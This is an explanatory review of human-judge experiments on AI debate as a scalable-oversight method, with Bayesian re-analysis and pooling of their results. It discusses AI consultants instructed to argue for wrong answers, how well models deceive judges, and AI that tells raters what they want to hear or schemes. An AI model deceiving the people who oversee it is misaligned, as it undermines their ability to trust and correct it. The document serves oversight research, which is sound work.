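# Bayesian estimation and pooling of small human-judge studies of AI debate

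## What the experiments ask and why single results leave doubt

AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. Researchers have tested it with human judges in a handful of small experiments, some of which used people in place of the AI systems, and the results conflict. In some experiments, judges did better after a debate than after hearing one unreliable expert, while in others the researchers detected no difference. Most of the experiments were too small to settle the question alone. Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about a quantity with a probability distribution and uses data to revise it, so a small experiment can still provide some evidence, and several can provide more evidence together.

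### A question about a story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked a judge why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the science-fiction story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. One answer was that he wanted scapegoats for a plan of his own, and the other was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. The judge had no access to the story and started by giving each answer a 50% probability.

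In the debate, two people who had read the story each argued for one of the answers. The debater for the second answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States," and after the first round the judge put 70% on that answer. The other debater pointed to the Cubans' later arrest and then to a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. After three rounds the judge put 99% on the scapegoat answer, which was correct.

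In the other procedure, consultancy, the judge hears from only one expert. Here the consultant had to defend the wrong answer and kept returning to the "disturbance" remark over eleven speeches. The consultant mentioned the arrest only when the judge asked what the case for the other answer would be, and never quoted the passage about the planted invoice. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, suspecting that the consultant was hiding something. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts to make a point, so they illustrate the two procedures but don't test them. When the language model GPT-4 argued instead, the judge answered the same question correctly under both procedures.

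In Michael and colleagues' version of debate, both debaters write their opening statements without seeing each other's, and then take turns. A turn can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of word-for-word quotation that the software marks as genuine. The judge can question either side, gives a probability for each answer after every round, and decides when to stop. A scoring rule rewards the judge for probability placed on the correct answer and deducts a little for each extra round, which discourages the judge from having the whole story read out piece by piece.

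Consultancy works the same way but with one expert, who gets twice the space per turn. The consultant's assigned answer is correct exactly half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, as would a judge who picked a debater at random. Other teams have changed the number of rounds, stopped the judge from asking questions, or compared debate with a judge who gets no expert help.

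### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

The story task stands in for a problem in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments whose readers don't understand the science well enough to check it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Michael and colleagues argue that if raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, training will produce models that merely sound truthful. They designed consultancy as a worst case of this situation, in which one knowledgeable adviser has no opponent and the listener cannot check what the adviser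 says.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them compete for a human judge's verdict, so that each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a contest it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They considered whether this is true in any particular setting to be an empirical question, and called for experiments with people.

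Debate is meant for questions that the supervisor cannot answer, but the experimenter needs an answer key to grade the judges. A hidden-text task, in which the experts can read a source that the judge cannot, meets both requirements but is somewhat less realistic, because having read a story is a narrower advantage than being the better reasoner. Results so far are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the same word for earlier work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports gains in some settings and null effects in others.

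### Forty judgments per procedure

Part of the conflict may be due to chance. Suppose an experiment collects 40 judgments after debates and 40 after consultancies. Judges are right 32 times with debate (80%) and 28 times with consultancy (70%). This example assumes that the 80 judgments are independent, which is seldom quite true in real experiments.

The usual analysis assumes that the two procedures are equally good (the null hypothesis) and computes the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.30 here, which is not statistically significant because it is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap in accuracy runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of consultancy to 29 points in favour of debate, so the experiment does not show that debate made no difference.

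The power of an experiment is the probability that it will detect a real benefit of a given size. If debate truly raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, an experiment of this size has a power of about 18%, so more than four in five such experiments would miss the benefit. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that a null result becomes more ambiguous as power falls. It may count against the theory, or the data may simply be insensitive, as Dienes (2014) explains in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, and the p-value does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

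Suppose judges are right 30 times out of 40 under each procedure. The p-value is 1, the highest possible, but the interval for the gap extends 19 points either way, so the tie doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. If judges are right 300 times out of 400 under each procedure, the p-value is again 1, but the interval extends only 6 points either way. That result is evidence against any benefit much above 6 points.

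Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect. Pawel and colleagues re-examined 15 null results from a project that repeated published cancer-biology experiments. The project had counted 11 of them as successful replications because neither the original result nor the repeat was significant. Only 4 of the 15 pairs were precise enough to rule out effects beyond even a generous margin.

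When a small experiment does reach significance, it can overstate the effect. If consultancy yields 28 correct judgments out of 40, debate needs 36 for p to drop below 0.05 (p is about 0.06 at 35 and about 0.03 at 36). So if the true gap is 10 points, the experiment can reach significance with consultancy at 28 only by showing a gap of at least 20 points, twice the real one. The confidence interval for 36 against 28 runs from 3 points to 37, so the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

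Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that it grows as power falls. By their formula, significant results from experiments like the invented one would overstate the true effect by a factor of about 2.4 on average. Simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* gave a smaller factor of 1.8 at a power of 0.22. A reader who sees only the significant debate experiments will therefore overrate debate. Taking every non-significant experiment as a refutation would lead a reader to underrate it.

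### The terms of a Bayesian analysis

A Bayesian analysis of the same 80 judgments replaces the verdict of significant or not with a distribution over possible effects. It needs a measure of the effect first. The odds of a correct judgment are the number right divided by the number wrong, and the **log odds ratio** is the natural logarithm of the odds under debate divided by the odds under consultancy:

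ln[(32 ÷ 8) ÷ (28 ÷ 12)] = ln(4 ÷ 2.33) = 0.54

Zero means no difference, a positive number favours debate and a negative one favours consultancy.

The **prior** is the probability distribution that the analyst gives to the effect before seeing the data. Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021), in *A Puzzle of Proportions*, discuss a common default for comparing two proportions, a bell curve (normal distribution) for the log odds ratio with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It favours neither procedure, and it places 95% of the probability on effects between

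0 − 1.96 × 1 = −1.96 and 0 + 1.96 × 1 = 1.96,

that is, on odds ratios between about one seventh and seven. This leaves room for large effects in either direction, probably more than anyone expects of debate.

The **likelihood** is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity. Take the debate judgments alone. If the true accuracy is 80%, the probability of exactly 32 correct out of 40 is 0.156; if it is 70%, the probability is 0.056. So

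0.156 ÷ 0.056 = 2.8,

and an accuracy of 80% fits these judgments 2.8 times as well as one of 70%. For both procedures together, the likelihood of the log odds ratio is roughly a bell curve centred on 0.54. Its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision, is √(1/32 + 1/8 + 1/28 + 1/12) = 0.52, almost as large as the estimate.

The **posterior** is the distribution that results from multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. When both are bell curves the answer is simple. van Zwet and Cator give the formula: multiply the estimate by the prior variance, and divide by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error. Here the prior variance is 1 and the squared standard error is 0.275, so the posterior mean is

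0.54 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.275) = 0.42.

The prior has pulled the estimate towards zero, and it pulls harder when the data are less precise. Van Zwet and Cator recommend this shrinkage as a remedy for the winner's curse, but how well it works depends on how closely the prior matches the range of effects that really occur. The posterior probability that debate beats consultancy is about 82%.

Bell curves are approximations that can mislead when samples are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated AI evaluations with known true accuracy and found that standard 95% intervals built on this approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. The approximation does little harm in the invented case. The chance that debate is better is about 84% when calculated exactly, with a prior that treats every accuracy from 0 to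 100% as equally plausible for each procedure.

A **credible interval** is a range that contains the effect with a stated posterior probability. The posterior here has a standard deviation of 0.46, so its central 95% is

0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.46, or about −0.49 to 1.33.

If judges are right 70% of the time with consultancy, these limits correspond to an accuracy with debate of 59% to 90%. Given the prior, the effect has a 95% probability of lying between the limits. A 95% confidence interval does not support that statement, because its 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true effect over many repetitions.

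The **Bayes factor** compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data. Let one hypothesis be that the log odds ratio is exactly zero, and the other that it follows the prior above. The first gives the observed estimate of 0.54 a probability density of 0.449 and the second a density of 0.315, so the Bayes factor in favour of no difference is

0.449 ÷ 0.315 = 1.4.

Someone who began with even odds between the hypotheses would now assign a 59% probability to no difference. On the verbal scale that Dablander and colleagues cite, Bayes factors from 1 to 3 are weak evidence, those from 3 to 10 are moderate, and those above 10 are strong. The larger of the two ties now provides stronger evidence for no difference, as it should. The Bayes factor in favor of no difference is 2.2 for 30 out of 40 under each procedure and 6.2 for 300 out of 400.

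The same data give an 82% probability that debate is better and a Bayes factor that slightly favors no difference at all, and neither figure would justify a confident claim about debate. The figures differ because the two calculations start from different assumptions. The 82% comes from a prior that spreads probability over a continuous range of effects, so an effect of exactly zero has no probability of its own. The Bayes factor compares an effect of exactly zero with an alternative that spreads its probability widely, much of it over large effects that the data do not support.

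### From one experiment to several

More judgments would help, but they are expensive to collect because people must read stories, argue and deliberate. A cheaper option is **pooling**, which combines the estimates from several existing experiments into one and gives more weight to the more precise estimates. If ten experiments each found a slight advantage for debate, together they could leave little doubt, provided that all ten measured the same thing.

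The true effect of debate may differ from one experiment to the next, beyond the scatter that chance produces. This variation is called **heterogeneity**. Debate might help a great deal when the judge cannot see the text and hardly at all when everyone has the same information. It might help when skilled people argue and fail when a mediocre language model does. An average over experiments could then be precise and still be a poor guide to the next setting where someone wants to use debate. Whether several weak studies can together settle a question that none settles alone depends on how much their true effects vary, as well as on how many judgments they contain.

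## The human-judge experiments and their results

In at least seven experiments since 2022, people have judged which of two answers was right after reading arguments for both. Four of these experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge must rely on a single expert who may be lying, so they measure what adding an opponent does. The other three compare judges who saw arguments for both answers with judges who saw none, so they measure whether reading the arguments helps. Debate could do well on one comparison and badly on the other, because a lone dishonest expert may leave a judge less accurate than no expert would.

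### Human debaters and hidden stories

Michael and colleagues' 2023 experiment is the only one of the four consultancy comparisons in which people did the arguing. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The experiment used only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. The judge chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor. All the stories were science fiction, so general knowledge was little help. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

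Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal argument. They were probably better at making and following arguments than most people an AI company might hire to rate outputs.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.04 from a test that compares two proportions. The percentages in their analysis of mistakes fit 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, so judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. The gap is 10.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 21. The result is only just significant, since one more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised the p-value to 0.06.

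The test also treats the 250 judgments as independent, which they were not. The same few people judged repeatedly, several questions came from the same story, and some questions appeared in more than one debate. The team started collecting debates in February 2023 but devised consultancy only in June, so the two procedures had different mixes of participants. Some judges would have had months of practice before their first consultancy, and if practice made any difference, it should have favoured consultancy. Michael and colleagues acknowledge these problems and report checks with partial controls.

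Individual skill mattered a good deal. Two judges, who also co-wrote the paper, were right in all 36 of the debates they judged. The remaining judges were right in 94 of 118, or 80%. Comparing that 80% with the 74% for consultancy would be unfair, because the same two people may also have judged consultancies. A few very good judges can shift the result of a study this small by several percentage points.

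Judges saw less of the story in debates than in consultancies, so debate's advantage did not come from showing them more of it. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the text, while consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Debate also did better on the scoring rule that rewarded judges for the probability they placed on the right answer. A judge who stopped at once with 50% on each answer would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure judges did worse on average after a consultancy than if they had stopped at once. Deductions for extra rounds explain at most about 0.2 of that shortfall, and the rest comes from judges who were confident in the wrong answer.

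The mistakes differed between the two procedures. In 13 of the 25 wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 11 of the 24 wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 8 the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate would become more accurate with better debaters and more patient judges, while consultancy would become less accurate with better consultants. They concede that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that the dishonest debaters in their study may have missed strategies that would have worked.

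### Language models as debaters

In the same project, GPT-4, a March 2023 model that is now several generations old, also argued in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 68 of 87 debates (78%) and 61 of 76 consultancies (80%). The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 15 points in favour of consultancy to 10 points in favour of debate. The upper end is almost the same as the benefit from debate between humans, so these data are weak evidence that debate between models did not help.

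Michael and colleagues attribute the result mainly to GPT-4's lack of skill. As a consultant, it was poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

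The team sees a hopeful trend in this contrast, with greater skill making debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, but the trend is based on only two levels of skill. A direct test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy was larger with human experts than with GPT-4 gives a p-value of about 0.13, so chance could explain why one result was significant and the other was not.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit from debate with a slightly newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, from November 2023. The questions and stories were of the same kind. To make the model more persuasive, the researchers had it write 16 candidate arguments each time, and a second model, prompted to predict what a judge would favour, selected one. Every session lasted three rounds. Debaters had 150 words per argument and the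 consultant had 300, so the judge read at most 900 words either way. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story.

The researchers recruited 30 judges through a commercial annotation platform and kept 21, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations. They did not consider whether the judges' answers were correct. After five weeks of practice batches, each judge received 47 questions without feedback on the answers, which produced 953 judgments in total. The same judges took part in the whole comparison, so selecting them does not obviously bias the comparison between procedures, but untrained judges could well be less accurate.

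Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy in a static and an interactive version. In the static version, the human judge read a finished transcript, and in consultancy GPT-4-Turbo had asked the questions on the judge's behalf. In the interactive version, the judge could question the experts after each round. Overall, judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no expert. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions (p = 0.001 for static and p = 0.048 for interactive).

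Accuracy with debate was identical in the two versions, so the difference between these p-values must come mostly from consultancy. If the 953 judgments were spread evenly over the procedures, each had 190 to 240, and the two p-values correspond to an accuracy of roughly 76% for static consultancy and 81% for interactive consultancy. Their average is close to the reported 78%. On these estimates, asking questions helps judges a little with a single consultant but not in a debate. Khan and colleagues found it surprising that interaction did not improve debate, because questions let a judge steer the experts towards whatever remains unclear.

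Each judge contributed about 45 judgments, so the p-values probably understate the uncertainty. The static result would still be significant if the uncertainty were somewhat larger, but the interactive result might not be.

Khan and colleagues also read the transcript of every wrong verdict. In debates, the most common cause of error was a weak case from the debater with the right answer, usually because of badly chosen quotations. In consultancies, it was that the judge failed to extract key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Both findings agree with the error analysis of the earlier human debates. Khan and colleagues also note two limitations. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and models trained to be helpful and honest may be easier to supervise than models that set out to deceive.

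Consultancy's accuracy varied little across these hidden-text comparisons, at 74%, 80% and 78%. Debate's accuracy ranged from 78% with GPT-4 to 88% with GPT-4-Turbo, with human debaters in between. Even 88% probably leaves some room for improvement. People who could read the full stories scored about 89% on QuALITY's hard questions, but Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all such readers had answered correctly, so they expect full access to yield more than 89% on theirs. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% for their similarly filtered questions.

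### Claims on which judges already have a view

Outside the laboratory, judges often start with an opinion on the question, unlike a judge who has never heard of Pashkov the spy. Two later experiments tested debate with judges who already had opinions, and neither used a hidden text.

In a 2025 experiment, people in the United States judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, for instance that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation. Half of the initial judges held mainstream views about the pandemic, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Judges answered at the start, wrote a response to the consultant or debaters in each of three rounds, and then answered again.

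Judges were right in 70.1% of 448 debates and 60.0% of 448 consultancies. If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 4 to 16 points. But each judge completed six to nine sessions on average, so the sample holds less information than the same number of independent sessions would. The abstract also mentions claims about climate change, but according to the appendix, only language models judged those.

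The selection of judges is a more serious weakness. Sixty-eight people judged consultancies, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. If the 17 people left out had done no better than guessing and had judged an average number of consultancies, the other 51 would have scored about 63% with consultancy, which would reduce debate's advantage from ten points to less than seven. The debate judges had also already practised on similar claims, which might account for some of the remaining advantage.

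Debate's advantage was 15 points among judges with mainstream views and 5 points among sceptics. The researchers suggest that debate particularly helps people with mainstream views because it exposes them to competing evidence. However, the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant in their model (p = 0.13).

Carro and colleagues describe that experiment as the closest to their own, published in October 2026. They removed one of its problems by having each participant judge a single session, so no judge could carry lessons from one debate to the next. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people follow, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such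 flights, constraining an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that the idea wasn't viable.

The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and each wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds. Their advantage over the lay judge was their greater knowledge of science, as they had no secret source. Carro and colleagues regard such knowledge as a broader kind of expertise than access to a story. They also note that the questions needed specialist knowledge but little reasoning, and that no outside expert had verified the statements.

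Before seeing any arguments, participants said whether they accepted a general claim about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist. They then picked one of the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and picked again. About half of the participants held the false general belief, which made them likely to pick the wrong statement at first.

The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions. Among the 92 who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with a p-value of 0.028. Among the 80 in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.25% to 48.75%, with a p-value of 1. Carro and colleagues say that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. These p-values compare accuracy before and after within each group, so they don't test whether debate did better than consultancy. The answer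 to that question depends on which figures one compares.

After the session, 53 of 92 debate judges and 39 of 80 consultancy judges were right, a modest lead for debate of 8.9 points. The 95% interval runs from 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate, and the p-value is about 0.25. Debate's lead in improvement over the session is much larger, at 18.8 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. The two measures differ because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. Part of that initial gap came from the mix of judges, since 60% of the consultancy group held the true general belief, compared with 51% of the debate group.

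The number of judges who changed their minds is more informative than either gap. The lone consultant corrected errors about as often as the debaters did, but talked far more judges out of the right answer. Among judges who started out wrong, 19 of 54 (35%) switched to the right answer in the debate group, compared with 16 of 39 (41%) in the consultancy group. Among those who started out right, 4 of 38 (11%) abandoned the right answer in debate, compared with 18 of 41 (44%) in consultancy. If both groups had started at 50% accuracy, the same rates of switching would have brought debate to 62% and consultancy to 49%.

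Two of the other conditions can be used to check the size of debate's effect. In both, participants read the same kind of debate and answered on their own before discussing it, either with other people or with two language models. Their accuracy after reading the debate rose by 11 points in one condition and 4 points in the other, but neither rise was significant. The significant 16-point rise was the largest of the three, and it came from the group with the lowest initial accuracy.

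Across all three conditions, 157 of 324 answers (48.5%) were right before any discussion and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. This gain of ten points is probably the better estimate, and chance is unlikely to explain it, since 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it. The comparison with consultancy remains uncertain because the consultancy group still has only 80 people. Its final accuracy was 9.9 points lower than that of the combined debate groups, with a p-value of about 0.11.

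Carro and colleagues also report results for groups of three judges who voted. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% when the majority decided, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. They formed these groups afterwards from participants in the same three conditions, so the votes add no new individual judgments to the evidence.

In the remaining condition, 89 participants read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for participants who answered about the statement they had seen debated. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that debate's benefit carries over to related questions. However, the interval for the difference between the two groups extends about 14 points on either side of zero, and accuracy in the carry-over condition was not significantly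 above 50%, so the results are consistent with both full carry-over and none.

### What judges' confidence adds

The four experiments agree more on judges' calibration than on their accuracy. Calibration matters because a supervisor needs to know when to trust a verdict. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% but accuracy did not rise, so judges were overconfident by about 25 points. After a debate, confidence averaged 68% and accuracy 58%.

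The COVID-19 experiment measured the same thing with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the truth. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so after a consultancy judges scored worse on average than if they had always said 50%.

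In the 2023 experiment, judges' final confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the gaps were nearly equal, at 16 points for debate and 17 for consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, and their judges tended to be underconfident. Excluding static debates in which the judge's confidence was below 75% left 65% of the questions, and judges answered 94% of those correctly.

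Most of these comparisons share the weaknesses of the accuracy results because they come from the same judges and sessions. But they make it less likely that debate works only by pushing judges harder towards whichever answer they already favour.

### Debate against no expert help

The remaining experiments had no consultant. Parrish and colleagues ran two of them in 2022, well before models could argue as fluently as they do now, and used arguments written by people. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* states its result in the title, and a follow-up with two turns per side had the same result. Both used questions from QuALITY, but judges had limited time to read the text instead of no access to it. Carro and colleagues list the two among the early failures of short debates.

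Recchia and colleagues made a similar comparison in the first of two studies in 2025. Their 192 participants had an accuracy of 0.73 when they saw arguments for both answers and 0.69 when they did not. This four-point gap is smaller than any of the positive gaps between debate and consultancy.

Khan and colleagues' study allows a similar comparison, because some judges had no expert and saw only the question and the two answers. Those judges were right 60% of the time, so debate's 88% is a gain of 28 points. Most of that gain doesn't depend on having two sides, since consultancy alone raised accuracy to 78%, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. When the judge knows nothing about a story, any expert who must quote it accurately conveys useful information.

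The first answers in Carro and colleagues' experiment can also serve as a no-help baseline, although the same people answered twice. Debate added about ten points to that baseline in the combined groups, and consultancy added nothing. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore means different things in the two experiments, because consultancy already helped judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment but only made them more confident in Carro and colleagues'.

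This difference affects which results can be combined. The null results from 2022 do not contradict the positive results against consultancy, because Parrish and colleagues did not test a lone adviser. The 28 points in Khan and colleagues' experiment also do not belong in an average with the 10 points from human debaters. An analysis of what the opponent contributes can use only the comparisons with consultancy.

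### The results side by side

The table gives whole-number counts where the published percentages determine them. The third column gives the models' release dates. A further step converts these accuracies to log odds ratios, because a ten-point gap is a larger difference in log odds near 90% than near 50%.

| Experiment | Task | Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison | Reported outcome |
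|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden story | People | 130 of 154 (84%) | Consultancy: 71 of 96 (74%) | p = 0.04 |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Hidden story | GPT-4 (2023) | 68 of 87 (78%) | Consultancy: 61 of 76 (80%) | No significant difference |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Hidden story | GPT-4-Turbo (2023) | 88% | Consultancy: 78%; no expert: 60% (953 test judgments in total) | Against consultancy, p = 0.001 static and p = 0.048 interactive |
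| COVID-19 experiment, 2025 | Truth of contested claims | GPT-4o (2024) | 70.1% of 448 | Consultancy: 60.0% of 448 | Debate better by 10 points |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Unfamiliar science and technology | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 53 of 92 (57.6%), up from 41.3% before | Consultancy: 39 of 80 (48.75%), down from 51.25% before | Before and after: p = 0.028 for debate, p = 1 for consultancy |
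| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, one turn | Story with timed access | People | No gain | No arguments | Debate did not help |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two turns | Story with timed access | People | No gain | No arguments | Debate did not help |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025, Study 1 | Choice between two answers, 192 participants | Arguments for both answers | 0.73 | No such arguments: 0.69 | Gap of 4 points |

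## Putting the results on one scale

A pooled estimate needs one number from each experiment, and all the numbers must measure the same quantity. The experiments with human judges measure four different quantities, sometimes within a single study.

### Which comparison to pool

Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which measures what an opponent adds, and with no expert, which measures how much a whole debate helps an unaided judge. In Parrish and colleagues' experiments, judges received the arguments in addition to evidence they already had. Carro and colleagues' experiment recorded answers before and after the debate, which show how far a debate moves people from their first guess.

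In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also gave arguments to judges who already had other help. All participants could consult a language model, GPT-3.5, about four questions: two on law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group was four percentage points more accurate, which corresponds to a log odds ratio of about 0.19, with a standard error of 0.16. Nobody told the model to defend a wrong answer in these conversations, so the result is only weak evidence about debate in which the model might be lying. A participant who always accepted the model's own direct answer would have scored 75%, more than either group. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did improve accuracy on the questions that the model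 had got wrong, an effect that is not visible in the overall average.

Averaging across the four questions would produce a number with no clear meaning. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the same debates give a log odds ratio of 0.73 against consultancy and 1.59 against no expert. Log odds ratios add along a chain of comparisons, so the difference of 0.86 is the effect of consultancy against no expert. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy changed the log odds by −0.10. Pooling results from the two baselines would make this difference in the effect of consultancy look like a difference in the effect of debate.

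The comparison with consultancy has the most estimates, five from the four experiments. Consultancy also resembles a common situation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

### An easy baseline to beat

Beating consultancy may not prove much, because in half of consultancy sessions the judge never hears anyone argue for the right answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions with language models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy on every type of task, but they thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline because consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with answering unaided, debate helped most judges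 when the task involved a text they couldn't see, but it brought little or no benefit on the other tasks.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) say more bluntly in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win over consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

Michael and colleagues' figures show how much depends on that half. Judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant defended the wrong answer. If the sessions were evenly split, the overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when the consultant defended the right one:

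0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 60% = 74%

Now suppose that the consultant is right nine times out of ten and the judges behave exactly as before:

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%

Accuracy in consultancy would then slightly exceed debate's 84%, but the judges would be no better at spotting a false answer, and they could score 90% by always accepting the consultant's answer.

### The case for keeping it

Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to be a worst case, and the even split serves that purpose. A model may learn to tell its raters what they want to hear without anyone asking it to. In consultancy, experimenters deliberately produce such misleading advice to measure its effect.

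Recchia and colleagues point out that an even split has a statistical advantage because it provides as much data on wrong advice as on right advice. If the consultants in Michael and colleagues' 96 sessions had been right 90% of the time, only about ten sessions would have tested whether judges can catch a false answer, which is what a supervisor most needs to know.

The even split is also linked to incentives. Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for consultancy. They propose judging a procedure by how much better an expert does by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Their measure, the agent score difference, uses the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the expert's answer. If a judge gives 0.8 to a truthful expert's answer and 0.6 to a lying expert's, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29.

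With a simpler score, though, accuracy is enough. Let *h* be the share of honest consultants whom the judge believes and *l* the share of dishonest ones. The reward for honesty is *h* − *l*. With an even split, accuracy is (*h* + 1 − *l*) ÷ 2, so

*h* − *l* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The same formula holds for debate, where *h* and *l* are the winning rates of the honest and dishonest debaters. For Michael and colleagues' human experts, the reward for honesty is 0.48 in consultancy and 0.69 in debate. The equivalence does not hold for the logarithmic or squared-error scores that Sudhir and colleagues use. It still means that accuracy under an even split reflects how strongly a procedure favours honest experts, even if it poorly predicts how often people would be right with an ordinary adviser.

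"Worst case" overstates what some of the experiments achieved. GPT-4 was a poor liar, which made consultancy a stronger baseline for debate than it would be with a skilled deceiver. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges accepted wrong answers more often when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them. They suspect that the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder than average. A consultant that is sincerely mistaken could therefore be more dangerous than one instructed to lie.

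### Other baselines

In **open consultancy**, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger proposed it in the 2024 post *Open consultancy*, arguing that even an AI system that may be scheming can safely choose its side if training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Khan, who led the 2024 debate experiment, objected that non-experts will struggle to tell truth from lies when they hear one side at a time. A model can argue plausibly both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge might accept either argument alone but has to choose between them in a debate.

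Kenton and colleagues' results give both of them some support. Their consultant chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, and on those tasks open consultancy led to higher accuracy than a debate in which one side had chosen its answer. But when the expert chose wrongly, judges noticed far more often in the debate. High average accuracy in open consultancy depends heavily on current models being honest and competent. Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who believes whatever the model says, and who would therefore do very well with today's models while providing no oversight.

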